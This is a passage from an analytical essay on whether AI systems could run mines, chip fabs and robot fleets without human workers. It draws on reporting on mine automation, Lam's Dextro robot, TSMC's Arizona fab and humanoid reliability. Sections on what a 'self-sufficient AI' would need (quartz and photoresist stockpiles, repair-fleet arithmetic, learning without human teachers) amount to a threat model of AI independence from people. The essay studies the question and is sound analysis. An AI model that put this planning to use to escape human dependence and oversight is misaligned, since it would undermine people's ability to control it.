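Mining Magazine similarly finds that automation has eliminated roles more often than it has put workers out of a job. Australian mines have long been short of staff, so they usually move trained people into other jobs. Newmont's Boddington gold mine retrained many of its drivers and drill operators to supervise machines from a control room, according to Evans, though some chose to leave.

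More recently, companies have been less reassuring. In August 2026 BHP told workers at Mining Area C, a huge Pilbara mine, that it would cut jobs as driverless trucks arrived. Rauso's *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine* cites industry sources who estimated that up to about 10 percent of the 1,596 staff could lose their roles, not counting those who might move elsewhere in BHP. That would leave more than 1,400 people at the mine, so most of the workforce evidently has jobs other than driving trucks. The cuts understate the conversion's total effect, however, because they come from only the last of its phases.

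BHP still trains people for repair work. Its academy near Perth offers apprenticeships in heavy diesel mechanics, mechanical fitting and boilermaking, as Rauso reports, although the company recently cut up to two dozen training and office jobs there. An Australian skills body, however, expects the number of welders and flame cutters, and of truck drivers, to fall by more than 10 percent by 2028, Evans reports. If that happens, some repair work will shrink too, whether or not robots are the cause.

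Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, warns in the same article that people who supervise automated machines can become complacent and fail to notice when something goes wrong. She compares them to pilots who forget how to fly. If mines had fewer experienced people each year, it would become harder to train an AI on their knowledge, unless someone had already recorded it.

### High-purity quartz

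A self-sufficient AI would need far fewer mines than there are today, but it would still need some small ones. Chipmaking, for example, depends on very pure quartz. Manufacturers grow large silicon crystals from molten silicon held in a quartz crucible, then slice the crystals into wafers. The molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible's surface, so any impurities in the quartz can end up in the crystal. Chipmakers also need a steady supply of crucibles because they wear out.

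Few known quartz deposits are pure enough for making crucibles, and mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply much of the world's best quartz. An AI that lost those mines would have to find another deposit or a better way to purify ordinary quartz before its crucibles ran out.

Driverless trucks like those GlobalData counted pay off where a mine moves enormous amounts of rock along the same roads, as in coal, iron ore and copper. A quartz mine moves far less, so its owner saves little by replacing a few drivers. The mine also needs a plant to crush the rock, separate out other minerals and wash the quartz with acid, and the plant's pumps and pipes corrode. Lee's argument that owners will keep people for the last few jobs therefore applies especially well to small, specialized mines, even if the whole chip industry depends on those mines.

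Wafer production uses so little purified quartz that a warehouse of it, or of finished crucibles, could keep production going for years without any mining. Iron ore and coal are much bulkier, but an AI that had stopped growing would need less of them and could recycle a lot of metal.

If AIs did have to mine a material, a large open pit would probably need the least labour per tonne. Li Binghao, who leads a mining technology laboratory at the University of New South Wales, told Evans that fully autonomous operation will become more common in open pits, at least for well-defined tasks. He expects underground mines to remain only partly autonomous for the foreseeable future.

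Even an open-pit mine couldn't run for long without repairs. If each of 78 trucks needed a mechanic once a month, the fleet would need two or three repairs a day, and the crushers and conveyors would add more. Spare trucks could cover for broken ones for a few weeks, but a mine with a single crusher might stop much sooner. AIs could make repairs less urgent by installing a second crusher and running the mine only until they had filled a stockpile. The robots could then take months to repair the machines before the mine had to run again.

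## Running and repairing chip factories

An AI with a stockpile of quartz would still need a fab to turn it into chips. Lee supposed that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly for repairs, and he was largely right. In a modern fab, machines carry and process nearly all the wafers, and people clean, repair and install those machines.

### How wafers move

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months. Machines repeatedly coat it with thin films, print patterns on it with light and etch away unwanted material. Between steps, up to 25 wafers travel in a sealed plastic pod that keeps out dust.

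A vehicle carries the pod along a ceiling rail and lowers it onto a shelf, called a load port, at the front of the next machine. The vehicle and the port exchange signals to coordinate the handover. According to the trade site ManufacturingTomorrow, an industry standard called E84 defines these signals, so a fab can combine vehicles and machines from different makers.

According to Learn Semis' teaching page *Automation And Factory Systems*, the pod's door then latches onto the port, a door on the machine's side opens, and a robot inside the machine takes out the wafers without exposing them to the room's air. Engel and Golra, who work for the automation company Agileo, note that fabs increasingly rely on standard loading units for this, with some robots working in ordinary air and others in a vacuum.

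Software decides where each pod goes. One program records which steps each wafer has completed, and another chooses the next machine and sends a vehicle. If every suitable machine is busy, the pod waits in an automated store, which can retrieve it in under 30 seconds.

All of this is already in use. Hirabara (2026) says in *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* that wafer transport has become more automated since fabs began using 300-millimeter wafers around 2000. By 2024, the Korean manufacturer SEMES had shipped 10,000 overhead vehicles, according to Digital Today. TSMC claims in *An Innovation Pioneer* that automated systems in its Taiwanese fabs save 13 million manual tasks a year. The company has also divided the packing and unpacking of new wafers into 16 steps that machines can do.

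Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that even modern fabs still use people to move materials between floors and unpack products. In older fabs, workers still push pods on carts. A pod is a rigid box of standard size, and carrying it is mostly navigation, so mobile robots should be able to take over this work.

### What still needs hands

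TSMC expects its first three chip factories in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people directly, or around 2,000 each. Many of these employees study data and adjust settings, which an AI could do from a computer. The total doesn't include the equipment makers' service engineers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, has roughly 10,000 people in customer support worldwide, and many of them work inside customers' factories.

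The most frequent physical job is servicing process chambers, the sealed spaces where machines coat or etch wafers. Residue collects on the walls and parts wear away. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency* explains that fabs usually replace parts on a schedule, for example after several hundred wafers. Servicing a machine too often wastes production time, but waiting too long can cause a sudden breakdown.

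Lithography machines, which print the patterns, are more complicated than etching chambers. The most advanced ones make extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at about 50,000 drops of molten tin a second. Tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to replace the mirror and realign the machine. A fab has many etching chambers but only a few of these machines, so it loses much more production when a lithography machine stops.

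Other equipment sits outside the clean room, much of it on a floor below called the sub-fab. Vacuum pumps there clog with powder from the gases used in processing. A crew can swap a clogged pump for a spare and send the old one to a workshop, though the pump is heavy and has several pipes attached. The fab also needs extremely pure water, so workers replace filters and membranes in its water plant. Others connect gas cylinders, some holding gases that catch fire in air. A fault in the water or gas supply can stop many machines at once, just as a cooling fault can stop a whole data hall.

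Installing new equipment is probably the hardest job to automate because it involves so little repetition. A robot that cleans chambers can practice the same movements thousands of times, but few fabs have installed even one of ASML's latest lithography machines. The machine arrives in about 250 crates, and assembling the first one at a customer's site took about 250 engineers six months.

### Cleaning an etch chamber

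Cleaning an etch chamber shows how much of a fairly routine job robots can do. The chamber uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut patterns into a wafer. This leaves a polymer film on the walls, and flakes of it could ruin later wafers. The plasma also wears away a ring around the wafer. The details differ between machines, but the job goes roughly like this.

| Step | What the job requires | What a machine can do |
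|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop production | Sending wafers to other chambers | Software does this already |
| 2. Make the chamber safe | Removing toxic gas, cooling the chamber, letting in clean gas, locking off the power | Software can run the valves and pumps, but a technician usually fits the locks |
| 3. Open it | Disconnecting whatever is in the way and lifting the lid | A hoist can take the weight while a technician guides it |
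| 4. Take out worn parts | Removing the ring and other parts without spreading dirt | Mostly manual work |
| 5. Clean the walls | Removing the polymer | A robot can do this on some machines |
| 6. Fit new parts | Placing the ring very precisely around the wafer's position | A robot can do this on some machines |
| 7. Close it | Checking the seal, lowering the lid, tightening the bolts evenly | A robot can tighten the bolts on some machines |
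| 8. Check for leaks | Pumping out the air and watching the pressure | Software can detect a leak, but a technician may have to find and fix it |
| 9. Requalify it | Processing test wafers and measuring them | The machine's own robots load the wafers, and an engineer or software judges the results |

Robots can help with steps 5 to 7. Lam Research, an American manufacturer of etching machines, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. It is an arm on a mobile base, with exchangeable tools. Lam claims that Dextro installs parts more than twice as accurately as a person and avoids the 5 percent error rate of tightening vacuum bolts by hand (Tom's Hardware, *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*). According to The Robot Report, it can also clean the walls without anyone taking apart the lower chamber, a job for which people have to wear heavy breathing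 equipment.

If Lam's claims are right, its Dextro robot already does some of the most delicate parts of the job better than a technician. That counts against Lee's view that robots are too crude for skilled manual work, at least where the exact position of everything is known. Dextro doesn't need a human-like hand, because it carries a special tool for each task.

But Dextro needs a human operator to control it, according to Price (2024), in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*. Buying one for every machine would make no economic sense, so the fab moves each Dextro between chambers as they come due for service. At launch it worked on only two of Lam's models, Flex G and Flex H, according to the company's announcement on 3D InCites.

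Lam is now extending Dextro. On a July 2026 call with investors, its chief executive, Tim Archer, said the number of maintenance tasks Dextro can automate had doubled since the start of the year, according to Statementdog's transcript, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. He said that fabs that make flash memory had used it first, that fabs that make working memory were starting to adopt it, and that the rollout was still in its "very early stages." In his opening remarks he didn't say how many tasks it could automate before the doubling, how many robots were in use or how often they needed help, so it is hard to tell how much human work has disappeared.

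### Why fabs might replace their last technicians

Archer's remarks also bear on Lee's doubt, raised in reply to Collier, that a fab would run much faster without its workers. If it wouldn't, Lee thought, the owner would save little more than their wages. Archer claimed that Dextro gets more repairs right the first time, so machines spend more time working and the fab makes more chips. With demand as high as it is now, those extra chips could be worth much more than a technician's salary.

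Replacing people would also remove a source of contamination, as Shulman noted, and technicians are hard to find. Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* reports that vacancies are growing faster than the supply of skilled people. Fab owners therefore have more reason than most to automate beyond 99 percent.

Factory owners have more incentive to automate some tasks than others. A robot that places a ring more accurately than a person raises output, but one that opens a lid just as well as a person saves only a few minutes of labor. Owners might automate the precise steps first and leave people to do simple, awkward ones for years, even though an AI without human help would need robots for both.

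### Robots at work in fabs

Besides Dextro, the best-documented robots in fabs do inspections. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has used Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot at its Vermont fab for more than four years. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two Spots in Singapore made more than 90,000 inspections in sub-fab areas between April and November, about 200 a day each. They walked nearly 900 kilometers and completed 99 percent of their missions.

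GlobalFoundries says these inspections help it fix machines before they break. That saves production time, but people still make the repairs. A roboticist or technician may also have to deal with failed patrols. If the two robots each made ten patrols a day and 1 percent failed, there would be a failure about every five days.

Humanoids are at an earlier stage. In December 2025 the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics announced that it would use a humanoid called RoBee, made by the Italian company Oversonic. *European chipmaker STMicroelectronics deploys humanoid robots in semiconductor production for first time* (Ngo, 2025) describes this as apparently the industry's first use of humanoids in production. By March 2026 the company planned to use more than 100 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*.

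STMicroelectronics has demonstrated a humanoid loading a wafer carrier into a machine. Modern fabs do this with overhead vehicles that run on rails, but many old fab buildings can't accommodate the rails, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*. These humanoids would therefore help old fabs catch up with new ones rather than take over the repairs that people still do in new fabs.

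Texas Instruments also plans to put humanoids on its production lines. They are Walker S2 robots from the Chinese company UBTECH, according to Dallas Innovates' *Texas Instruments To Deploy Humanoid Robots on Its Chip Production Lines*. GlobalFoundries will test Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, starting in early 2027. The two companies haven't decided which tasks to give it, so the test isn't yet evidence that a humanoid is useful in a fab.

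A hundred humanoids carrying wafers would be a small sign of the growth Lee is watching for, but they would be weaker evidence about self-sufficiency than a few humanoids that could replace vacuum pumps without help.

### Plans for fabs without workers

Samsung, which has some of the most ambitious plans, said in early 2026 that it would turn its factories, including its chip plants, into AI-driven ones by 2030. These factories may still have human workers. In March, Samsung showed a video in which a mobile robot takes a part to a faulty machine and hands it to a humanoid robot, which inspects the machine. According to the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, a Samsung executive said the system would cut the time needed to restore production by about two-thirds.

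The video shows a plan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026) reports that Samsung's chip division set up a permanent robotics team only on September 1. The team will probably start with equipment maintenance, much of which contractors now do. It is still deciding where robots should travel and work, and how workers should store the parts. It also has to standardize repair procedures, which differ from machine to machine.

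In late November, Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) noted that there were still no figures on how long Samsung's robots take or how often people have to intervene. Until Samsung publishes some, its 2030 date is better evidence of what the company intends than of what robots can do.

A survey of the industry suggests a later date, around the end of 2033. In July and August 2025, industry groups including SEMI, an international association of chip equipment suppliers and chipmakers, surveyed 79 people at companies such as Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. They asked how long it would take to fully automate preventive maintenance, the planned servicing that keeps machines from breaking. Kim reports in *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* that the average answer was 8.23 years. About half expected it to take ten years, according to 아시아경제's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야*.

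Cotra's date of early 2036 therefore looks less extreme to people in the industry than it might to outsiders. But the survey covered only planned maintenance, and self-sufficient AI would also need robots that could handle breakdowns and install new machines. The 79 respondents, who had agreed to answer questions about automation, may also be more optimistic about it than their colleagues.

The main obstacle they named, mentioned by 87.3 percent, was equipment not designed for robots. Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*, adds that more than 97 percent of the logistics for parts isn't suitable for robots. A robot might be able to install a new ring perfectly but not unpack it. SEMI wants manufacturers to agree on things like packaging, modular parts and a common way for robots to connect to machines.

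SEMI, which writes standards and so has an interest in promoting them, argues that the delay comes from this lack of standards and not from the technology. Samsung's experience suggests SEMI is at least partly right. But standardized packaging won't help a robot find a leak behind a pipe, and nobody will know how hard the remaining repairs are until engineers have dealt with the simpler obstacles.

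Kim says companies have so far automated maintenance only in isolated pilot projects. SEMI's Japanese branch has just set up two groups to write rules for maintenance robots, one on communication and one on safety. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are discussing a common charger for mobile robots. Common rules would matter a good deal to an AI without human help, because its robots would have to service machines from many manufacturers.

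### If every chip worker disappeared

Robots would need fab workers' knowledge as well as their dexterity. Lee argued that restarting the fabs might take decades if their workers vanished, because this knowledge would be lost. His example was a worker in Taiwan who knows that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain problem. According to AI Impacts, engineers throughout the supply chain learn much of their work through apprenticeship, and other companies have found that work hard to copy.

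Some of this knowledge would outlast the people who have it. Fab computers store the settings for each process and enormous amounts of sensor data from the machines. If the technician in Lee's example had entered the right settings, the computers would still have them. But the reason for those settings might be lost, and the AI would need to know it when a worn part made the old settings wrong.

Cotra's first reply was that companies would train AI on what these workers know, because replacing them is profitable. The AI should have plenty of examples to learn from. Lam alone has more than 40,000 chambers of one type in use. If technicians opened each one once a month, they would do almost half a million jobs a year, and an AI could learn what works from each one.

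Much of that experience currently goes to waste, though. 아시아경제 reports that technicians still record much of their maintenance by hand and each company has its own procedures and data formats. Kim says that limited access to data already makes it harder to predict when machines will fail. Chipmakers also have good reason to keep their methods from competitors. Cotra's reply therefore depends on companies starting to record what technicians do, perhaps with cameras, and letting somebody train an AI on the results.

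The cameras have a precedent from the Covid-19 pandemic. When travel stopped, ASML's specialists used headsets to see what engineers in distant fabs were seeing and guide them through repairs. An AI that took over the specialist's role could collect the training data as it worked. But video wouldn't capture what a bolt felt like, and Brooks thinks robots lack that kind of information.

Her second reply was that a very intelligent AI could learn by reading the manuals and experimenting. Lee agreed that both routes would be much better developed in ten years. How well experimenting works depends on how quickly the AI finds out what went wrong. A loose seal shows up within minutes because the chamber won't hold a vacuum, but other mistakes may appear only when someone tests the finished chips.

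If production takes three months, an AI whose own chips last five to seven years could complete only 20 to 28 production runs in sequence before those chips wore out. It could try many things at once in each run and catch most mistakes sooner by measuring wafers along the way, but even a brilliant AI would spend much of its time waiting. That seems consistent with a restart taking several years, but perhaps not several decades, if the machines still worked and the AI had enough spare parts.

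### TSMC's experience in Arizona

TSMC has recently had to teach its methods to thousands of newcomers, so its Arizona project is a useful test of how well this knowledge transfers. In 2020 the company announced a fab near Phoenix that would start production in 2024. It owned the process and could order the same machines it used in Taiwan. It also sent hundreds of American engineers to train there for long periods.

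In July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025, saying too few workers had the skills to install the equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local construction unions disputed that explanation and accused the company of looking for an excuse to hire foreign workers, so a lack of skills may not explain the whole delay.

The fab began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, slightly ahead of the revised schedule. That October, Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said the fab's share of usable chips was about four percentage points higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan.

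TSMC's experience in Arizona gives some support to Lee's view. The company had manuals, money and the right machines, but it still had to move people there who already knew the work. The problem arose during installation, which is also where robots have made the least progress.

But the delay was about a year, and the newcomers did learn. If the knowledge could hardly leave Taiwan, the Arizona fab wouldn't have matched Taiwan's results so soon. This fits Cotra's first reply best, because the AIs she describes would also learn while experienced workers were still around to teach them. Once one copy of an AI had learned a job, every other copy could have the same knowledge, whereas TSMC had to train its recruits one at a time.

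Arizona provides much less evidence about her second reply and doesn't test Lee's estimate of decades, because nobody there had to learn without teachers. A closer test would be to give a new team the machines and manuals for an older chip process, forbid them to contact anyone who had used it, and see how long they took to make working chips. This would be expensive, but engineers could try it on a single machine first.

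TSMC's latest expansion in Taiwan shows how quickly a production process can be copied to new factories when the experts are close by. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the company has been increasing production with its newest process, N2, at three facilities at once, which is very unusual, and is aiming for five in the first year. One of the sites is next to its research center. The speed seems to depend on many experienced people who can move between sites, and AIs trained on their work might be able to do the same job.

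### The suppliers behind a fab

A fab that could run itself would still depend on other companies' factories. Only the German company Zeiss can supply the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines. A few companies, mostly Japanese, make the best photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that machines use to print patterns. Others make valves, seals and the rings that Dextro installs. AI Impacts points out that each stage of the supply chain has only a few important companies, in different parts of the world.

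Many of these suppliers have less reason than TSMC to automate. A fab can recover the cost of a maintenance robot by using it on hundreds of chambers. A workshop that makes a few dozen special valves a month would have to pay engineers to adapt a robot to each job, and might never recover the money. The general-purpose robots that Cotra expects would spread development costs over many industries, so a small workshop could buy the same robot as everyone else.

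Cotra's answer deals well with the price of the robot but less well with the knowledge it needs. A supplier with 30 workers produces far fewer examples to learn from than thousands of etch chambers do. If only three people know how to finish a difficult part, it may be that no company will record them at work before they retire. The robot would then have to apply what it had learned from other work, and Epoch AI found that today's robots are weakest at this.

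If AI companies or chipmakers found that a small supplier was holding up production, they could change those incentives by paying to automate it or buying it outright, as Cotra expects. But they would have no reason to step in if a supplier always delivered on time, so it could remain dependent on a few people without anyone noticing.

AIs could cover some of these gaps with stockpiles. Metal valves and silicon rings take up little space and last for years, and a fab that only had to replace worn-out AI chips would use fewer of these parts than one that was expanding. Photoresist is harder to store because it usually keeps for only about six months to a year, even in a refrigerator. Unless the AIs found a longer-lasting photoresist, they would need a working chemical factory within about a year of losing their human suppliers.

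## How long robots last, and how many would be needed

Robots that ran fabs, mines and power plants would break down too, and without people, other robots would have to repair them or build replacements. Lee thinks today's humanoids wear out too soon for this. Checking that claim requires knowing how long a robot works between failures, how much work each repair takes and how many failures robots can't fix. Companies have published little of this data, but enough for a rough estimate.

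### Robots that worked for days

In 2025 Dyna Robotics, a California company, had a pair of fixed robot arms fold restaurant napkins for 24 hours without human help. The arms succeeded 99.4 percent of the time and worked 60 percent as fast as a person, according to RoboticsTomorrow (2025). Robotics and Automation News reports that they folded more than 700 napkins, or about one every two minutes, with perhaps four failures.

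Running for a whole day depends partly on software. Other robot foundation models often get stuck during long runs and can't recover without a person's help. Dyna's robots also work up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise online. But napkins are light, so folding them puts little strain on a robot arm.

Figure ran a longer trial in May 2026. Three of its Figure 03 humanoids sorted packages at a conveyor belt, turning each one so the barcode faced down. The company had planned an eight-hour shift but kept the robots running for 200 hours, and heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that no hardware failed. The robots handled nearly 250,000 packages, according to Human Progress' *Humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure*. That is about one every three seconds.

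TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* explains that the robots took shifts, so 200 hours seems to be the three robots' combined working time. TechRadar adds that some people doubted the demonstration was fully real.

Even taken at face value, 200 hours without a failure leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose failures happen at random and a robot's mean time between failures, the average time it works before breaking down, is T hours. The chance of 200 working hours without a failure is then

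e^(−200/T)

or 5 percent if T is 67 hours, 14 percent if it is 100 and 82 percent if it is 1,000. The run therefore suggests that T is more than 67 hours for this job, but it can't distinguish a robot that fails every few weeks from one that lasts for years. It may also flatter the robots, because Figure extended a test that was going well. If one had broken down on the third day, the company could have announced a two-day success.

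Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, noticed that the robots left some packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knocked one off the belt, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She was impressed by how long the run lasted, but thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than something ready for a real logistics center.

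Physical Intelligence has tested its software on customers' jobs. In a San Francisco laundromat, its π0.6 model controls robots from the company Weave that fold clothes, and specialists take over remotely when a robot gets stuck. Physical Intelligence (2026) measures autonomy there as a percentage of total working time. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, put it at 92 percent, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In a warehouse, a robot from another partner, Ultra, packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy.

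If the robots never needed help at the same time, one specialist could look after about 12 of them at 92 percent and nearly 28 at 96.4 percent. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's training also halved interventions per load of laundry, so these figures can improve without any change to the robots.

For self-sufficiency, the mean time between hardware failures matters more than how often specialists had to intervene. The specialists solved the problems without touching the robots, so an equally capable AI could do the same, but it couldn't fix a broken gear from a distance.

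### What broke at BMW

The best-documented humanoid in a car plant is Figure 02, which worked at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for industrial robots to weld, and had about two seconds to get the parts within 5 millimeters of the right position. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot worked 10-hour shifts on weekdays, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

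Figure wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles and to get through each shift without an intervention. Assembly Magazine points out that the company didn't publish how well it met those goals.

Figure disclosed that the forearm was the part of its robot that failed most often. A wrist that moves in three directions and its electronics have to fit into a small space there without overheating. The forearm also contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For its next model, Figure removed that board and the moving cables and connected each motor controller directly to the computer.

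This gives Lee some support, since the weak point was close to the hand. But Figure seems to have needed only ordinary engineering to address it, and the company learned what to change from six months of daily use. BMW was satisfied enough to invite Figure back, and plans to use Figure 03 for sequencing, or putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes a first demonstration.

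The company reports only "minimal hardware failures" at BMW, without the count needed to estimate durability. Two failures in 1,250 hours would suggest a mean time between failures of 625 hours, while ten would suggest 125.

Makers of industrial robots claim much better figures. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) cites claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, though the title makes clear that Sickler doubted them. An arm working 140 hours a week would take five and a half years to reach 40,000 hours. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the arm would run for more than six months between failures.

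Humanoids are unlikely to match this soon, because they have many more parts that can fail. If a humanoid had 40 motorized joints and each lasted 40,000 hours on average, one of them would fail about every 1,000 hours. It would also have a battery, which a fixed arm doesn't need, and it could fall over.

### Batteries

Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, and the best four-legged robots run for about two. Factory shifts last eight to twelve hours. McKinsey suggests battery packs that workers can swap within minutes, or fast charging during breaks. The Chinese carmaker XPeng has designed its humanoid, IRON, to find a charging cabin and plug itself in when its battery is low, according to Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China*.

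Battery life and charging time limit how many hours a robot can work. A robot that ran for two hours and then charged for one could work at most 112 hours a week. With a four-hour battery and the same charging time, it could work about 134. To work 20 hours a day, or 140 hours a week, it would need a faster charge or a fresh battery 35 times a week if each battery lasted four hours, or 70 times if each lasted two.

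The battery packs would also wear out. If each lasted 2,000 charges, a robot would use up one or two a year. Replacing them would be easy, since the robots would already be swapping packs every few hours, but the AIs would need factories to make new ones.

### Robots that service other robots

At Fukushima, a two-armed robot changes the tools and cameras on TEPCO's long robotic arm, a small example of one robot servicing another. But people control the two-armed robot, and people had to diagnose the long arm's stuck brake.

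Repair by replacement would especially suit a fleet of identical robots. Manufacturers could attach a forearm with one connector and a few large bolts, so that another robot could remove it whole and fit a new one. Once a robot had learned to change one knee motor, it could use the same procedure on millions of others.

Building robots by machine is easier than repairing them by machine, because a production line works with clean new parts in a known order, whereas a repair robot has to find out which worn part failed and remove it without damaging the rest. XPeng says it has automated more than 80 percent of the core processes on its humanoid production line, according to TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026), which adds that humanoid manufacturing in general still involves a lot of manual assembly.

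A fleet would also have to repair its repair robots. If only one kind of robot could change a hip motor, and too many of that kind were lost, all the others would gradually stop working. Robots that could repair their own kind would avoid this.

### How large the fleet would have to be

If a robot works T hours on average between failures and each repair takes R hours of another robot's time, the fleet spends a fraction R/T of its working hours on repairs. With an average of 100 hours between failures, 10-hour repairs would take 10 percent of the fleet's working hours, and 100-hour repairs would take all of them.

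The number of robots needed is therefore

N = W ÷ (s × h × (1 − R/T))

where W is the weekly hours of human work to replace, s is a robot's speed compared with a person's, and h is the hours each robot works per week. The example below uses assumptions, not measurements.

| Assumption | Value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| People to replace | 10 million, working 40 hours a week | Somewhat below Cotra's guess of tens of millions |
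| Robot speed | A quarter of a person's | Within the range Epoch AI found |
| Working time | 140 hours a week | Twenty hours a day |
| Time between failures (T) | 100 hours | Possible, given Figure's 200-hour run |
| Work per repair (R) | 10 robot-hours | Within Turyshev's range for a group of repairs that includes robots |

This gives

(10,000,000 × 40) ÷ (0.25 × 140 × 0.9) ≈ 12.7 million robots.

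Each robot would break down 1.4 times a week, so the fleet would have almost 18 million breakdowns a week. The schedule would be tight but possible. Of the 168 hours in a week, a robot would work for 140 and spend 14 under repair, leaving 14 for changing batteries and waiting for parts.

If robots could fix only 99 percent of robot failures, the fleet would lose 1.4 percent of its robots each week. Without new ones, it would shrink by half within a year. Keeping it at 12.7 million would take about 9.2 million new robots a year.

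This is another version of Lee's last 1 percent. Today people could fix the remaining failures, so the owner would need a small repair crew, not a factory making millions of robots. An AI without people would need the factory, or robots that could fix nearly everything.

More durable robots would also help. The next table varies only the time between failures and keeps the assumption that robots can fix all but 1 percent of them.

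| Hours between failures | Robots needed | New robots needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.3 million | about 21 million |
| 100 | 12.7 million | about 9.2 million |
| 1,000 | 11.5 million | about 840,000 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 million | about 83,000 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 hours reduces the fleet by only 9 percent, because robots already spent just a tenth of their time on repairs, but it cuts the number of replacements by a factor of eleven. Robots that left only 0.1 percent of failures unfixed would reduce replacements nearly as much without lasting any longer. Lee may be right that robots wear out too soon for owners who want cheap labor, but a fleet of such robots could still survive if its repairs were good enough.

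The replacements in the table don't include robots that wear out with age. If every robot wore out after five years, a fleet of 12.7 million would need about 2.5 million replacements a year, however good its repairs were. The two figures overlap, because some of those robots would already have broken down beyond repair.

Replacements also take work. If robots can't fix a share u of failures, and building a robot with all its parts takes B robot-hours, the fleet can sustain itself only if

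(R + uB) ÷ T < 1

and it also needs enough time left over to run everything else. In the example, a robot that took 1,000 robot-hours to build would use up another 10 percent of the fleet's time. One that took 9,000 would use up all that remained.

Binder's price of $30,000 per robot gives a very rough idea of B. If it all paid for labor at $30 an hour, a robot would take 1,000 hours of human work to build, or 4,000 hours for robots working at a quarter of human speed. Repairs and replacements would then occupy half of the fleet's time, and the fleet would need about 23 million robots. Some of the price pays for machines and profit, which lowers the estimate of B, but many factory workers earn less than $30 an hour, which raises it. R should also include the time robots spend making spare parts, so the estimate of 12.7 million robots is probably too low unless the AIs have a large stockpile.

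Humanoids wouldn't have to do all the work. If fixed arms working at human speed did half of it, the AIs would need about 1.4 million arms and only 6.3 million humanoids. Factories already have 5 million industrial robots. If each arm lasted 40,000 hours between failures, the 1.4 million arms would have about 5,000 breakdowns a week in total. An AI planning to live without people would therefore have a strong reason to use fixed machines wherever it could and humanoids only for jobs that no other machine could do.

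### How many humanoids companies make

Companies make far fewer humanoids than this, but the number is growing quickly. Chinese manufacturers shipped 14,400 in 2025, about 80 percent of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies around 18,000 worldwide. Unitree alone shipped 5,500, according to Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

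Humanoid output roughly tripled in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Its count reached more than 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the first half and expected about 60,000 for the year, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

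Differences in definition may explain part of the gap between the two firms. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports Unitree's complaint that AgiBot, the largest seller, counts robots with wheels as humanoids. The draft ISO standard would support Unitree, since it requires a humanoid to travel on legs. The distinction would hardly matter for AIs that needed workers in a building with flat floors.

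What the robots do matters more. El Diario Web gives these shares for the first half of 2026.

| Use | Share of humanoids |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Research and collecting data | 27% |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

So only about 3,900 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, but "commercial" could include a robot that greets customers in a shop. According to IT之家, Counterpoint said that humanoids in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, and that most of the growth came from places like theme parks, stores and reception desks. Counterpoint expected faster growth in logistics, electronics and car manufacturing in the first half of 2027.

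Lee said that a rapid rise in production would show he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. A tripling in one year is the kind of change he had in mind, but robots that perform in theme parks are weak evidence about repair work. If the growth Counterpoint expects in factories arrives, it will be much stronger evidence against his view.

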